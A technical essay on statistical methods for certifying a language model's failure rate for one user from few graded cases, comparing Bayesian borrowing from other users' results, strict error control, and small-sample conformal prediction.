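Kopp-Schneider and colleagues compared all these methods on one planned trial of a treatment in 40 children, after 12 of 40 adults had responded to it. If 12 of the children responded, the probability that the response rate in children was above 20% would be 93.8% from the children's data alone, 95.9% with a hierarchical model, 96.9% with a power prior at *δ* = 0.5, 97.7% with an evenly weighted mixture and 98.4% with the adaptive power prior. With a threshold of 95%, every form of borrowing would have changed the decision.

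### Why a few cases seldom reveal an atypical user

The adaptive methods borrow less when a user's results conflict with everyone else's. When the goal is to certify that a model is reliable, only failures count as a conflict, so a run without failures always increases the weight on the other users' results.

This can do harm because atypical users also have clean runs fairly often. A user with a true failure rate of 15% gets seven clean drafts 32% of the time, compared with 70% for a user at 5%, so a clean run is only about twice as likely for the typical user. Suppose that one bookkeeper in 20 has a rate of 15%, all the others have 5%, and she doesn't know which kind she is. Seven clean drafts lower the probability that she is the exception from 5% to 2.4%, but most of her confidence still comes from exceptions being rare.

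Even a few failures may not reduce the borrowing much. With the mixture that includes the uniform prior, one failure in ten drafts leaves 92% of the weight on the other users, two leave 78%, and three leave 45%. A user with a failure rate of 15% has a 54% chance of seeing at most one failure in ten drafts, so in just over half of such tests the method would still borrow almost fully from people for whom the model works much better.

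The bookkeeper would need 27 drafts for a clean run to be 20 times as likely for a user with a 5% error rate as for one with a 15% error rate. That is nearly as many as the clean-run test requires without any borrowing. The methods for limiting borrowing work well with larger samples, or when users differ enormously. With seven to ten cases, she has to rely mainly on what she knows about her clients to judge whether she resembles the other users.

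### Stating only a few beliefs

A full prior requires more knowledge than anyone usually has. The provider may know that most bookkeepers have a failure rate below 5%, but not whether the rates follow a beta distribution. When the test produces few or no failures, such details can determine the result, as the imaginary failure in the power prior did.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the beliefs that the assessor can defend and, as Salako and Zhao did for correlated tests, takes the worst prior consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, develop it for self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor is confident only with probability *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, a value below the tolerance *τ*. After a clean run, the worst prior puts all the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, where it predicts the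 clean run least well. It puts the rest just above *τ*, where a bad model has the best chance of a clean run. The confidence that the failure rate is at most *τ* is then at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-\tau)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles. Conservative inference, which takes the assessor's prior belief into account, requires only 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

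The same is true at the bookkeeper's scale. The last four rows of the table use percentages taken from Beta(2, 38).

| What she states about the failure rate before the test | Clean drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% sure that it is at most 2% | 9 |
| 90% sure that it is at most 5% | 14 |
| 80% sure that it is at most 5% | 29 |
| 58.7% sure that it is at most 5% | 48 |
| As above, and 91.2% sure that it is at most 10% | 16 |
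| As above, and 18.3% sure that it is at most 2% | 13 |
| The whole Beta(2, 38) distribution | 7 |

If the bookkeeper uses only one belief from the fitted distribution, she needs more drafts than if she ignored the other users. Each further belief rules out some of the most pessimistic priors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers a related claim, that the software will handle a given number of future tasks without failure. It shows that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the beliefs become more detailed. Three percentages reduce the bookkeeper's requirement from 29 drafts to 13 without any assumption about the shape of the distribution between them, though she still has to trust that the percentages apply to her.

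Some beliefs about other users are not enough on their own for her tests to raise her guaranteed confidence. If the provider tells her only that 91.2% of bookkeepers have a failure rate of at most 10%, the worst prior puts that 91.2% at exactly 10% and the rest just above it. Both groups are then about equally likely to see a run with no failures, so her guaranteed confidence stays at 91.2% however many drafts she grades.

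The worst prior also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad's worst prior for future tasks differs from the one for an upper bound on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one claim to support another will give an overly optimistic result.

The method also extends to using evidence from one setting in another, such as a second city. For the bookkeeper, the other setting could be a colleague's work. Suppose she is 90% sure that the colleague's failure rate is at most 2%, and 90% sure that her own is no higher than the colleague's. Before the colleague grades anything, the bookkeeper needs 19 clean drafts of her own. If the colleague has 30 clean drafts, the bookkeeper needs 18, but if the colleague has 100, she needs 34.

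More good results from the colleague can therefore make her own test longer. The worst prior includes a 10% chance that her failure rate is above her tolerance while the colleague's is zero, and a long run without failures for the colleague makes that possibility more likely. Zhao et al. call this evidence "too good to be true". If she were certain that her failure rate was no higher than the colleague's, she could count the colleague's drafts as her own, and 30 would be more than enough. Even 99% certainty would be enough in this example.

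### A range of priors over a hierarchy of tasks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine a hierarchical model with a set of priors in a method they call HIP-LLM, short for Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models. It borrows between types of task instead of between users. Each broad domain, such as coding, contains related subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Within domain *i*, the success rate *θ*ᵢⱼ of subdomain *j* follows

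$$\theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\mu_i\nu_i,\,(1-\mu_i)\nu_i\bigr), \qquad \mu_i \sim \text{Beta}(a_i, b_i), \qquad \nu_i \sim \text{Gamma}(c_i, d_i)$$

Here *μ*ᵢ is the expected success rate in the domain. The strength *ν*ᵢ is an effective sample size that determines how much results in one subdomain change the estimates for the others in the same domain. Different domains don't affect each other. The method then weights the subdomains by the user's task mix. The assessor specifies a range for each of the parameters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and HIP-LLM reports the highest and lowest result over many combinations of their values.

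A one-level version shows how the ranges work. In this notation, the bookkeeper's Beta(2, 38) for failures has *μ* = 95% and *ν* = 40. Suppose she accepts any *μ* from 92.5% to 95% and any *ν* from 20 to 40. After seven clean drafts, the probability that her failure rate is at most 10% lies between 85% and 95%, depending on the prior. She needs 22 clean drafts for that probability to reach 95% under every prior. The least favourable prior is Beta(3, 37), which has the lowest *μ* and the highest *ν*.

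Choosing the ranges for *a* and *b* takes care because the two can vary independently. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, and translate this into *a* between 8 and 18 and *b* between 2 and 4. These ranges also allow *a* = 8 with *b* = 4, which has a mean of 67%, below the expected range.

HIP-LLM can also predict the chance of completing a run of tasks without a failure. For the bookkeeper with a Beta(2, 38) prior and seven clean drafts, the probability that the next ten drafts are all good is (45 × 46)/(55 × 56), or 67%. This may be more useful for planning a day's work than a limit on the failure rate.

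The experiments used four language models and four public test sets, two on coding and two on reading. The ranges for *a* and *b* were 1 to 12, which allowed an expected success rate from 8% to 92%, so the priors contained almost no information about the models. Changing the ranges for *a* and *b* mainly moved the estimates, while changing those for *c* and *d* mainly widened or narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest results. For the mix of tasks in the test sets, the expected chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%, and it fell sharply for longer runs.

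A simulation with a known true success rate of 58.6% compared HIP-LLM with three other Bayesian methods. The smaller samples had between 100 and 1,000 graded tasks in each of four subdomains. The table shows the results when the methods were given the correct task mix.

| Method | Median estimate | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subdomains, uniform priors | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% | 5.8 points |
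| Separate subdomains, priors centred on the truth | 58.0% | 55.4% to 60.4% | 5.0 points |
| HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical model | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% | 5.5 points |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% | 6.5 points |

The differences are small, and neither hierarchical model clearly improved on separate analysis with uniform priors. The prior that helped most was centred on the true answer, which an assessor wouldn't know. Using the wrong task mix mattered about as much as the choice of method. When the task weights were taken from the sizes of the data sets, the first method's error rose from 0.8 to 1.3 points. With ten times as much data, the methods nearly agreed. However, the published table for those samples must contain a mistake, because two of HIP-LLM's three median ranges lie entirely outside its own intervals.

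We can infer little from these results about someone with 30 cases, because even the smallest subdomain had 100. With so few cases, the choice of priors would matter far more, and HIP-LLM's range would show how much. The bookkeeper could also use the method to borrow results from the 200 other bookkeepers by treating each one as a subdomain, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Where the population data would come from

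To fit the prior, the provider would have to supply the number of graded drafts and the number of failures for each user, together with the configuration and the failure rule. Counts from 200 users would be enough.

The best-known public sources leave out at least one of these columns. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT and to Clio, a system for collecting privacy-preserving statistics on what people do with AI. Both describe tasks, so they could help estimate a typical task mix, but they don't measure how often the answers fail. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real usage data, so they used the sizes of public test sets as a stand-in for the task mix.

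Public test results record successes and failures, often for thousands of questions, but they are broken down by question rather than by user. They can give a rough average for a type of task but not the spread between users. Without that spread, we can't tell whether those thousands of questions are as informative as 5 of the user's own cases or 500. Llewellyn and colleagues also found similar questions in test sets, which makes the results less informative still. Chatbot Arena identifies individual users, but it records preferences, not failures.

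A provider may have more relevant data in its own records, such as ratings, complaints and corrected drafts, but users give such feedback selectively. To build a prior that the bookkeeper could rely on, the provider would have to ask a random sample of customers to grade a random sample of their own outputs, all using the same grading rule and model version. If 200 customers graded 30 drafts each, they would do 6,000 gradings in total, and each later customer in the example above would have to grade up to 22 fewer drafts.

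## Whether borrowed evidence protects each user or only the average user

If the provider collects those results, fits the Beta(2, 38) prior and certifies every bookkeeper who grades seven drafts and finds no failures, about 5% of the certificates will be wrong, as intended, provided its customers resemble the 200 in the data. But a bookkeeper whose failure rate is exactly 10%, the borderline case, has a 48% chance of passing (0.9⁷), and one whose rate is 15% has a 32% chance. These figures differ from the 5% because they are the chances of passing at a given failure rate, while the 5% is the share of certificate holders whose certificates are wrong.

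### Two error rates for the same test

Among 1,000 new bookkeepers whose failure rates follow Beta(2, 38), the model is too unreliable for 88. Each bookkeeper grades seven drafts, and the model passes for 716 bookkeepers, including 34 of the 88. So 4.8% of the certificates are wrong, but 39% of the bookkeepers for whom the model is too unreliable are still certified. Certifying everyone without a test would make 8.8% of the certificates wrong, so the seven drafts cut that share by only about half.

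The 4.8% also depends on who the customers are. If the next thousand customers' failure rates follow Beta(3, 37), with an average of 7.5% instead of 5%, about 15% of the certificates will be wrong. The 48% stays the same, because it depends only on the seven drafts.

### Why no borrowing method can do better

A cleverer way of borrowing might seem able to keep the test at seven drafts and still bring the 48% down to 5%. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues prove that this is impossible. Applied to the bookkeeper, their argument has four steps:

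1. The other users' results are already fixed when she starts grading. Whatever a method does with them, it ends with a list of results in her own drafts that earn a certificate. The list for the seven-draft rule has one entry, "no failures".
2. Strict control of false passes means that a model with a failure rate of exactly 10% produces a result on the list at most 5% of the time.
3. Every result on the list uses up part of that 5% and adds to a good model's chance of passing. For a good model with failure rate *q*, the gain per unit of risk from allowing *k* failures in *n* drafts is

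$$\frac{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}{0.1^k\,0.9^{n-k}}=\left(\frac{1-q}{0.9}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{9q}{1-q}\right)^{k}$$

4. Since *q* is below 10%, the last bracket is less than 1, and the gain shrinks with each additional failure. The best list therefore starts with no failures, then adds one failure, then two, until the 5% runs out. That is the exact test from her own cases. The order is the same for every *q* below 10%, so this test is the best for all good models at once. Statisticians call it *uniformly most powerful*.

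A borrowing method that respects the 5% limit can do no better than this test. The seven-draft certificate uses the same rule as an ordinary test that ignores all other users and requires only 52% confidence. Other users' results may give her a reason to accept weaker evidence, but they don't make her seven drafts more informative.

Because she counts whole failures, she can rarely use the full 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model. With seven drafts, a model right at the failure limit has a 48% chance of a clean run, so the exact test never certifies any model. She could use the 5% only by certifying about one clean run in ten at random, which nobody would accept. With 30 drafts, that chance falls to 4.2%, so she can certify after a clean run, but allowing one failure would raise the risk to 18.4%. A borrowing method can't sensibly use the remaining 0.8 percentage points either, because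 the only results rare enough to fit have eight or more failures.

The proof treats the other users' results as fixed, and one might object that they were random too. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, treated the earlier data as random for a trial with 25 new patients and 20 earlier ones. They compared each borrowing method with an ordinary test allowed the same false-positive rate, and borrowing did worse. In one simulation where the treatment worked, an adaptive borrowing method detected the effect 87.5% of the time and the ordinary test 90.1%, both with a false-positive rate of 11.3%. Random variation in the earlier data shifts the pass mark, which adds noise to the decision.

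The proof has one exception. If the bookkeeper's failure rate were certain to equal everyone else's, she could validly gain statistical power by pooling all the drafts into one large test. Assuming only that her rate is similar isn't enough. The 2023 paper points out that results relying on such an assumption are Bayesian and should be labelled as such.

Borrowing can be even riskier when comparing two models. Suppose a user wants to know whether a new model is better than her old one, and she borrows other users' results for the old one only. If the old model failed far more often for them than for her, the new one will look like an improvement even when it isn't. In a simulated trial with this structure, the false-positive rate could approach 100% when the earlier data had a fixed weight. An adaptive method kept it to about 7%, compared with an intended 2.5%. Borrowing reduced both false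 positives and false negatives when the old and new control groups truly matched, but a user can't tell from a few cases whether the old model fails as often for her as for others.

### The trial with 40 children

The paediatric trial mentioned earlier illustrates the theorem. The researchers want to show that more than 20% of children respond to a drug, and already know that 12 of 40 adults did. Without the adult data, 13 of the 40 children must respond. Every borrowing method lowers that number if the required probability stays at 95%. The last two columns follow from the binomial distribution.

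| Responders required | Method | False-positive rate if 20% respond | Chance of success if 30% respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Children's data alone | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 | Hierarchical model, power prior with *δ* = 0.5, or evenly weighted mixture | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 | Adaptive power prior | 16.1% | 69% |

To restore the 5% limit, the researchers can require a probability above 95%. They need 97% for the hierarchical model and the fixed power prior, 98% for the mixture, and 99% for the adaptive power prior. In each case the requirement goes back to 13 responders, so the trial is the same as it would be without the adult data.

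Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also describe an extreme method that uses adult data only if the adult and child response rates match exactly. If 30 of 100 adults respond, the rates match when 12 of 40 children respond. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the method has to accept the drug if 12 children respond, reject it if 13, 14 or 15 do, and accept it if 16 or more do. It would then accept a drug with a 30% response rate only 25% of the time.

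They still don't advise against borrowing. They conclude that gaining its benefits requires giving up strict error control, and that the main question is whether the outside information is trustworthy. They mention epilepsy trials in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted historical control groups even though the false-positive rate could in theory reach 100%.

### Correct on average across users

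Grading more drafts reduces the problem only slowly. Suppose a bookkeeper computes a 95% upper bound from 30 graded drafts and the Beta(2, 38) prior. The next table shows how often this bound exceeds the model's true failure rate for her, compared with the exact bound from the same 30 drafts alone.

| Her true failure rate | Coverage with the prior | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
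| 10% | 82% | 96% |
| 15% | 48% | 95% |
| 20% | 24% | 96% |

With the prior, coverage averaged over all users is exactly 95%. It is higher for users near the average and far lower for a small number of users.

The same pattern appears whenever an analyst estimates the prior from the groups themselves, a method called *empirical Bayes*. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give a formula for normally distributed measurements. If the groups' true means vary as much as the measurement error, a 95% interval for a group *d* standard deviations from the average has coverage

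$$\Phi(d+2.77)-\Phi(d-2.77)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 99.4% for a group exactly at the average, 96% at one standard deviation, 78% at two and 41% at three. The interval is narrow because it draws on the other groups, but its centre is pulled towards their average, and for an outlying group that is the wrong place.

Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, notes that the outlying groups are often the ones people worry about most, such as students with low ability or counties with high levels of radioactive radon gas. An analyst can allow for errors in estimating the prior, for instance by reserving for them one of the five percentage points of allowed error. But this only makes the average coverage more dependable and does not protect a particular outlier.

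### Intervals that hold for every group

An analyst can borrow evidence and still keep the coverage at 95% for every user. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, build on a 1963 method by the statistician John Pratt. Like any confidence interval, theirs contains the values that a test doesn't reject. The standard test rejects a candidate value if the observed mean would be among the lowest or highest 2.5% of results for that value. The coverage depends only on the two shares adding up to 5%, so an analyst can split the 5% differently for each candidate value.

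Yu and Hoff use the other groups' data to choose how to divide the test's 5% error rate between low and high results. For a candidate value far above the general average, they put nearly all of the 5% on low results. This makes the candidate easy to rule out when the group's own data lie closer to the average. The test still rejects the true value only 5% of the time, whatever that value is, as long as the group's own data aren't used to choose the division. Burris and Hoff stress that a poor model of the other groups therefore widens the intervals but doesn't change their coverage.

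They tested this on radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. Of the 82 counties with at least two measured homes, 77 got a narrower interval than the standard method gave, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average. In a simulation based on the same counties, ordinary empirical Bayes intervals were no narrower on average than the new method's, and their coverage ranged from 91% to 98% across counties. The new method does give a wider interval than the standard one for a group that turns out to be far from the others.

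This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns one-sided tests. A test that is good at detecting lower values is bad at detecting higher ones, so no test is best for someone who wants both a lower and an upper limit, and outside information can help them choose. The bookkeeper needs only an upper limit for a certificate, and she has already put the full 5% on that side, so she has nothing left to shift.

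The upper end of Pratt's interval always lies above the ordinary one-sided 95% bound, however strong the prior is. After 30 error-free drafts, a prior could at best move the upper end of her two-sided interval from 11.6% towards 9.5%, and she can already get 9.5% by using a one-sided bound.

Pass-or-fail data make even the two-sided gain harder to obtain, since the 5% can't be divided freely between a few possible results. Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, adapted three approximate intervals for proportions in this way, including Wilson's. Coverage improved, but the intervals became wider. For rates near 0 and 1, the intervals ran past the possible values, so Lei and Si added a penalty to discourage this. *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions* (2024) uses the binomial distribution itself with a beta prior. With a uniform prior, its method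 reproduces intervals that Theodore Sterne published in 1954.

### The provider and the unusual user

A provider with thousands of customers can make a good case for protecting the average user. If it required 29 clean drafts, only 2 of the 1,000 bookkeepers would get a wrong certificate, but it would refuse 589 of the 912 for whom the model is good enough. If it required seven, it would refuse 231. Some of those refused would give up a useful tool, and others would probably use it anyway without a certificate. If everyone stops at the first failure, the 29-draft test also takes about 16,900 gradings in total, compared with 6,100 for the seven-draft test. The provider can also check the average by asking a random sample of certified customers to grade more drafts. Strict control, by contrast, sets the length of the test as if everyone had a failure rate of exactly 10%, although few do.

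Medical regulators have moved in this direction. The FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* on the agency's January 2026 draft guidance explains that the usual limit on false positives may not be appropriate when a trial borrows information. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) adds that, with the FDA's agreement, a company may judge a trial design by averages such as the probability of a correct decision. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) describes setting such criteria as the fundamental difficulty of the new approach.

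The unusual user can object that the average doesn't describe her own risk. All 34 wrong certificates go to users in the same group of 88, while the others get a shorter test at almost no risk. If her failure rate is 15%, she has nearly a one-in-three chance of getting a certificate that leads her to check her drafts less carefully, and her clients then receive about one bad reply in seven. Unlike the provider, she can't offset that loss against hundreds of satisfied customers. If her clients stay unusual, she will also face the same risk each time the provider tests a new model this way.

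If, as far as she knows, nothing distinguishes her from the other customers, 4.8% is a fair statement of her risk after seven clean drafts. The 32% applies to someone whose failure rate is 15%, and she has no particular reason to think hers is. Once she knows that several of her clients work in the trade with unusual tax rules, the 4.8% no longer describes her risk. Conformal methods can offer guarantees within groups defined beforehand, which helps if the relevant group is known and large enough.

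The provider's argument therefore seems sound when failures are easy to correct or the provider pays for the damage, but much weaker when the user bears the loss and the provider cannot identify unusual users. In either case, the certificate should state both numbers, because many people will take "95%" alone to mean that the test stops 95% of unsuitable models.

### A stated cap on the false-pass rate

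Strict control and full borrowing are the two ends of a scale, and a user can choose a point between them. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider (2022), in *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation*, describe a simple way to do this. If *α* is the usual false-pass rate and *α*_full the rate with full borrowing, a weight *w* on the outside information allows

$$\alpha_w=(1-w)\,\alpha+w\,\alpha_{\text{full}}$$

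With *α* at 5% and *α*_full at 48%, a weight of 35% puts the cap at 20%. Their method keeps the sample size fixed and adjusts the pass mark. With seven drafts, the bookkeeper can't set a pass mark stricter than a clean run, so she has to grade more drafts. A clean run of 16 meets the cap.

The table shows how different requirements would affect the 1,000 bookkeepers. The last column adds up the errors, counting each wrong certificate as 19 wrong refusals. In the decision theory that Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider use, a 95% threshold is the right one for this weighting.

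| Clean drafts required | Chance of passing at 10% | Chance of passing at 15% | Wrong certificates | Suitable users refused | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 32% | 34 | 231 | 884 |
| 12 | 28% | 14% | 18 | 349 | 691 |
| 16 | 19% | 7% | 11 | 424 | 629 |
| 22 | 10% | 3% | 5 | 513 | 609 |
| 29 | 5% | 1% | 2 | 589 | 630 |

Going from 7 drafts to 16 removes most of the avoidable cost, and going beyond 16 changes the total very little. If everyone stops at the first failure, the average number of gradings per person is 6.1 for the 7-draft test, 11.6 for the 16-draft test and 16.9 for the 29-draft test. A cap of 20% is therefore a reasonable compromise for these customers and this ratio of costs. It reduces the chance of a false pass for a user with a 15% failure rate from 32% to 7%.

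The weight can also depend on how well the new results agree with the old ones. The formula then no longer gives the exact false-pass rate, but the user can still set a ceiling on that rate. This idea goes back to Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who proposed in 1952 to minimise the average loss subject to a limit on the worst case. A ceiling also protects against a mistaken prior. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2026), Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues point out that error rates at values that are improbable under the prior hardly affect the average if the prior is right, but matter much more if it is wrong.

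Their method for comparing a treatment with a control group also sets a lower limit, to protect against the opposite mistake. Suppose the model had worked badly for the other bookkeepers, and their results gave a Beta(3, 17) prior, with an average failure rate of 15%. Full borrowing would require 42 clean drafts, and a model that fails on 2% of her tasks would pass 43% of the time instead of 56%. If she doesn't let the false-pass rate fall below 3%, she needs at most 33 clean drafts.

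## Conformal guarantees from a small calibration set

The certificates so far limit how often the model fails, so a model that fails too often can't get one. *Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that any model can meet when a task has a short list of possible answers. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The bookkeeper could use it when the model sorts bank entries into her twelve expense categories, since each entry belongs in exactly one.

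### From graded entries to a set of categories

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the most common version, *split conformal prediction*. For the bank entries it has four steps:

1. She chooses a *score* that measures how badly a category fits an entry, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that category.
2. She draws *n* entries at random, works out the right category for each, and notes the score of that category. These entries are her *calibration set*.
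3. She sorts the *n* scores and takes the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest as her threshold. Here *α* is the share of misses she accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new entry, she keeps every category whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 19 entries and *α* = 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, she keeps every category to which the model gives at least 15% probability. For a train ticket, the model gives 97% to travel, so the set contains only travel. For a hotel bill with dinner, it gives 70% to travel, 20% to meals and very little to anything else, so the set contains both travel and meals.

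The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right category}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

and the proof is short. Consider the score of the new entry's right category together with the 19 calibration scores. If all 20 entries come from the same mix, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th. The set contains the right category if that rank is 18th or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

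This argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 20 entries is equally probable, but it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Random draws from her log are exchangeable with the new entry if it comes from the same mix, but the 19 most recent entries might not be. She also has to fix the score without looking at the calibration entries. The textbook version uses half the data to build a predictive model, but the language model already exists, so she can use all her graded entries for calibration. Any score gives the stated coverage, but a poor one gives large sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in practice.

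### How it differs from a bound on the failure rate

The 90% guarantee applies to the set, and the model's first choice may be wrong much more than 10% of the time. Even random guessing can reach 90% if the sets contain about eleven of the twelve categories. The method therefore never rejects a model, so the bookkeeper has to judge from the size of the sets whether the model saves her any work.

She might want to file an entry automatically when its set contains one category, and check the rest herself. But the 90% is an average over all entries. If 80% of the entries get a single category and all the misses are among them, 12.5% of the automatically filed entries will be wrong.

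Coverage can also be poor for one type of entry even when the average is good. She can prevent this with *Mondrian conformal prediction*, which means defining groups beforehand, such as entries from the trade with unusual tax rules, and calibrating each group separately. But it is hard to get a calibration set for each group from only 30 graded entries.

### How small the calibration set can be

The threshold in step 3 exists only if its rank is no higher than *n*. As *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) notes, this requires

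$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which is 9 entries for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only eight graded entries, a 90% set would always contain all twelve categories.

Even above the minimum, the result depends on which entries she happens to draw. Once she has set the threshold, her sets have some actual coverage, which she can't observe. The 95% or 90% is only the average of this coverage over all the calibration sets she might have drawn. If no two scores are equal, the actual coverage follows a beta distribution:

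$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

where *k* is the rank of the threshold. This holds whatever the model or the task, because the coverage is just the share of all entries that score below the *k*-th smallest of *n* random ones. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, proves that ties can only make coverage better.

With 19 entries and a target of 95%, the threshold is the largest score and coverage follows Beta(19, 1), so the probability that coverage is below *c* is *c*¹⁹. Coverage is below 95% for 38% of calibration sets and below 85.4% for 5% of them. The table gives the corresponding figures for other sizes.

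| Graded entries | Target coverage | Rank of the threshold | Chance that actual coverage is below target | One calibration set in twenty gives less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9th | 39% | 71.7% |
| 19 | 90% | 18th | 42% | 77.4% |
| 19 | 95% | 19th | 38% | 85.4% |
| 30 | 90% | 28th | 41% | 80.5% |
| 30 | 95% | 30th | 21% | 90.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 57th | 43% | 89.7% |

With more calibration entries, a threshold that misses the target misses it by less, but the chance of missing usually stays around 40% because the method is designed to meet the target only on average. That may be enough for someone who calibrates many systems, but the bookkeeper calibrates once and keeps the threshold she gets.

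### Corrections for a single calibration set

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a different promise: coverage of at least a chosen minimum, with a stated confidence. The user takes the lowest rank *k* at which the beta distribution puts at least, say, 95% of its probability above the minimum. With 100 graded entries and a minimum of 90%, the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. The average coverage rises to 95%, so the sets are larger. (Anyone who programs the method from the paper should note that the printed equation for this step has 1 − *α* where the guarantee requires *α*.)

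The researchers had engineering in mind, such as fast approximations to aerodynamic simulations, and tested only on artificial data. They drew prediction errors from a known distribution, calibrated on 100 or 1,000 of them, and repeated this 10,000 times. With 100 errors, the standard method's coverage was below its 90% target about 46% of the time and below 86% about 10% of the time. The corrected method kept coverage above the minimum as often as promised. The experiments confirm the formula, which already follows from the beta distribution, but don't show how large the sets would be on a real task.

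A similar correction in *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) returns "infeasible" when there are too few cases for the requested guarantee. It can also cover a fixed number of future tasks, where the results vary by chance too. With 29 graded entries and the largest score as her threshold, the bookkeeper can be 95% confident that the long-run coverage is at least 90%. She needs 33 graded entries to be equally confident that the sets will contain the right category for at least 18 of her next 20 entries.

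### Why the clean-run numbers return

In that example, 29 is also the length of the clean run she needs for a tolerance of 10%. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, she needs 59 entries, which is also the length of the clean run she needs for a tolerance of 5%.

To see why, call an entry *difficult* if its score is among the highest 5% of all the entries she might ever draw. If her calibration set contains at least one difficult entry, the largest score is a high enough threshold for the sets to cover at least 95% of entries. Coverage is below 95% only if she draws no difficult entry, and with 59 draws the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A model that fails on exactly 5% of tasks has the same probability of passing a clean-run test of 59 tasks. Using the second-largest score as the threshold corresponds to allowing one failure and takes 93 entries. Using the third-largest corresponds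 to allowing two failures and takes 124.

A different score makes the two methods almost identical. Suppose the model ranks the categories from most to least likely, and the score is the rank of the right one. If the first choice is right for all 29 calibration entries, the threshold is 1 and every future set contains only the first choice. The guarantee that these sets contain the right category at least 90% of the time is then exactly the clean-run certificate. If the right category ranks second for one entry, the certificate test fails, while the conformal method raises the threshold to 2 and returns two categories for every entry.

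Statisticians have studied this kind of guarantee since the 1940s, calling the sets *tolerance regions*. Hulsman shows that a more recent method based on upper confidence bounds also gives the same sets when a set is judged only by whether it contains the right answer.

### Why replies in free text are harder

The bookkeeper can list all twelve categories but not every possible reply to a client. Methods for free text therefore sample some answers from the model and build the set from those. If none of the samples is right, no threshold can put a right answer into the set. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the usual score is also undefined for a calibration question whose samples are all wrong.

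In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) calls a question *matchable* if at least one sampled answer agrees with the reference answer. The method asks the model to restate the question in several ways, samples answers to each version, and forms a prediction set from groups of answers with the same meaning. The set's coverage can't exceed the share of matchable questions, so a 90% target can't be met if only 40% of questions are matchable.

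One remedy is to limit the guarantee to questions that look matchable. Azizi trains a simple classifier to select them before the model answers. If 15% of the selected questions are not matchable, coverage on the selected questions is at most 85%. Across 30 combinations of models and data sets, average coverage was 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions.

These experiments used questions with reference answers, which the bookkeeper's clients don't supply. If she sampled ten drafts for each of 30 questions, she might have to grade all 300 to calibrate the method. A client also wants one reply, so she would have to read the whole set and choose one. A bound on the failure rate of her drafts is more useful to her.

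### Calibrating on other users

Suppose a new bookkeeper has graded no entries, but 200 others have. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, show that pooling all the others' entries isn't valid, because one bookkeeper's entries resemble each other more than they resemble a new bookkeeper's. Their simplest solution is to draw one entry at random from each of the 200. If the new bookkeeper is herself a random draw from the same population, her first entry and the 200 drawn entries are exchangeable, and split conformal prediction works as before.

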